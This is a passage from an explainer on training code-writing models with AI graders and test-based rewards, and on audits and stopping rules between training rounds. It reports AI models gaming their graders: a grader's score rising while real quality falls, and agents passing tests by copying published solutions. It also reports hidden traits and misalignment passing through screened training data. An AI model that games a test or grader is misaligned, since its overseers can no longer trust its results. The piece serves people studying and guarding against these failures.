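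The closest evidence for code is a single round of DPO by Weyssow and colleagues, in which the training grader's score rose while the HumanEval score fell by eight points. Good agreement before training doesn't rule this out. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that, on mathematics problems, students exploited a more accurate grader more often than a less accurate one.

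### When the student is its own grader

A fixed grader can't learn to catch the mistakes that remain. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model as student and grader, so the grader changed as the student trained. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,775 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt, graded each answer three times, and trained with DPO on its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. The new version repeated the process.

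| Version | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (human data only) | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Second | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Third | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model became slightly better at grading without any new grading examples. The initial grading examples mattered much more, raising agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Those rankings covered a fixed set of answers written by people, so they don't show how well the third version graded its own much longer answers. GPT-4 judged the wins, and some of the improvement could come from a preference for longer answers. The researchers acknowledge this and leave open whether the model was exploiting its own grading.

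The simpler loop, which added only top-scoring outputs to the fine-tuning data, did not improve the model. With 11,254 perfect-scoring answers added, the model won 29% of comparisons with the ordinary fine-tuned version and lost 30%.

Unlike a student grading itself, a stronger fixed grader can catch mistakes that the student doesn't understand, and its scores are comparable across rounds. If the grader changes along with the student, a higher average could mean better answers or a more lenient grader. Self-grading also risks self-preference, since the same habits shape both the answers and the grades.

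### Running the programs instead

Developers can score programs with test results instead of a grader's opinion. Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, trained GLM-4.7-Flash this way to write and repair C++ code. For an exercise on cleaning up phone numbers, they ran 12 checks on each program. A program received a reward of 1 for passing all 12, −1 for failing all 12, and 2/3 for passing 10.

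The evaluation covered several versions of the model on 26 tasks. If a program failed the tests, the model received the errors and tried again. The two results columns therefore show the same model's first and second tries, not two rounds of training.

| Version | Solved on the first try | Solved within two tries |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9% | 17.3% |
| Fine-tuned on 260 examples | 36.5% | 46.2% |
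| After further training, ending with phone numbers | 43.3% | 58.7% |
| Trained on a mix of C++ tasks | 45.2% | 61.5% |

The figures in the last row overstate how well the method works. They come from four selected trials, and six of the 26 tasks were in the training data. The trained models also received information about the required interfaces that the original model didn't. Comparing the second and third rows is fairer because they use the same kind of prompt, but with only 26 tasks, a difference of seven points could be due to chance.

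Training with tests also had side effects. Between the second and third rows, the student model went from solving the phone-number task in one of four trials to solving it in all four, but on a simple date calculation it went from three successes to none. Developers therefore need to test the student on tasks it hasn't just practised.

Tests have consistent errors too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that faulty programs that pass the tests teach the student the wrong behaviour, and that coding agents sometimes pass by finding the published solution online. Partial credit can also mislead. If seven of ten tests use lists with an odd number of values, the original median function scores 70%, while a better design with one typing error might score zero. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that the share of tests passed is a poor measure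 of progress towards a fully correct program.

One response is to write new tests as the student improves. In *Code-A1* (2026), a second model learns to write valid tests that the student fails, and the student's reward also depends on tests it failed earlier. A fixed grader model can't get harder to pass in this way. But a loop that relies on tests alone doesn't reward clear or useful comments.

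### Traits hidden in approved data

A student may also pick up traits that nobody can see in the programs it trains on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. Students fine-tuned on the numbers came to prefer the same animal. According to Anthropic's account of the work, the transfer wasn't reliable when teacher and student had different base models.

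The teacher wrote the data in that experiment. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher can pass on a preference just by choosing data. A neutral student wrote five number sequences per prompt, and a copy of the same model, told to love an animal, picked the best and worst. They trained one student on these choices with DPO and another on the reversed choices. The first student was more likely than the second to name the target animal on 96% of questions for lions and 82% for cats, but only 52% for pandas, which is about chance.

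A second round strengthened the effect with ordinary fine-tuning and weakened it with DPO. The judge in these experiments chose sequences by their probabilities. When it gave its choice in words, as most graders do, the results were weaker and sometimes in the opposite direction.

Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge's scores can also transfer a trait to the student during reinforcement learning. They detected this in 17 of 46 valid settings, and the effects were small. The judge was the student's own base model, and they detected no transfer with judges from another family or with larger judges of 8 billion parameters. A stronger, unrelated grader may therefore pose less of this risk.

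Using dissimilar models isn't complete protection, though. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) selected examples from ordinary preference data to produce a chosen trait, such as answering in a language that the data didn't contain. The same selections worked on different model families. Each example favours the trait only slightly, but thousands add up, so reading them one at a time may reveal nothing.

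These selections were deliberate, whereas a grader with a normal rubric selects mainly for other things. The size of the general effect is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. Still, a student can turn out badly even if the grader approved every example it was trained on. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Developers therefore need to test the trained student itself, including on subjects unrelated to the training data.

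### Checks between rounds

A fresh human audit in each round is the most direct protection against drift, but it is better at finding new kinds of mistakes than detecting small changes in quality. With 200 random programs per round, the difference between two rounds has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the audit probably wouldn't detect the fall from 61% to 57% in the median example. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 1,200 programs per round.

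But even the small audit would find about 78 functions with the same even-length bug after round 1. Developers could then add one test with four numbers to remove every remaining faulty function. For comments, auditors can compare docstrings from the latest round with earlier ones without knowing which are which. Average docstring length is also a useful warning sign and is very easy to track.

Developers can also update the grader with new human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated that training a new reward model on fresh human data in each of $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to final quality, for the same total distance $d$. Their calculation relies on simplifying assumptions, and they didn't test it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) makes the related point that the safe amount of optimisation depends on how many human comparisons were used to train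 the grader. Such data is expensive and slow to collect (*CARE*, 2026), so many projects keep the same rubric throughout.

Between audits, a second grader not used in training can track progress. The separate grader in *Rubric Dropout* cost 20 times as much per token as the training grader, which is affordable for occasional checks. The second grader should come from another model family, but it may still share a blind spot with the first. If both miss the even-length bug, both sets of scores will rise steadily. A falling score from the second grader is therefore a good reason to stop, but a rising one is only weak evidence that training is still helping.

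Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training without a second grader. They had the student answer with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the student learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training grader's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it could not be used to tell when to stop.

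Changing what the grader rewards can slow the decline. In *Rubric Dropout*, ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step raised the largest student's late score on science questions from 50% to about 57%. The score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. Developers should therefore save the student after every round and decide in advance how large a fall in the independent measure will end the training. When the measure falls that far, they should return to the best saved version, which in the median example is the student from round 1.
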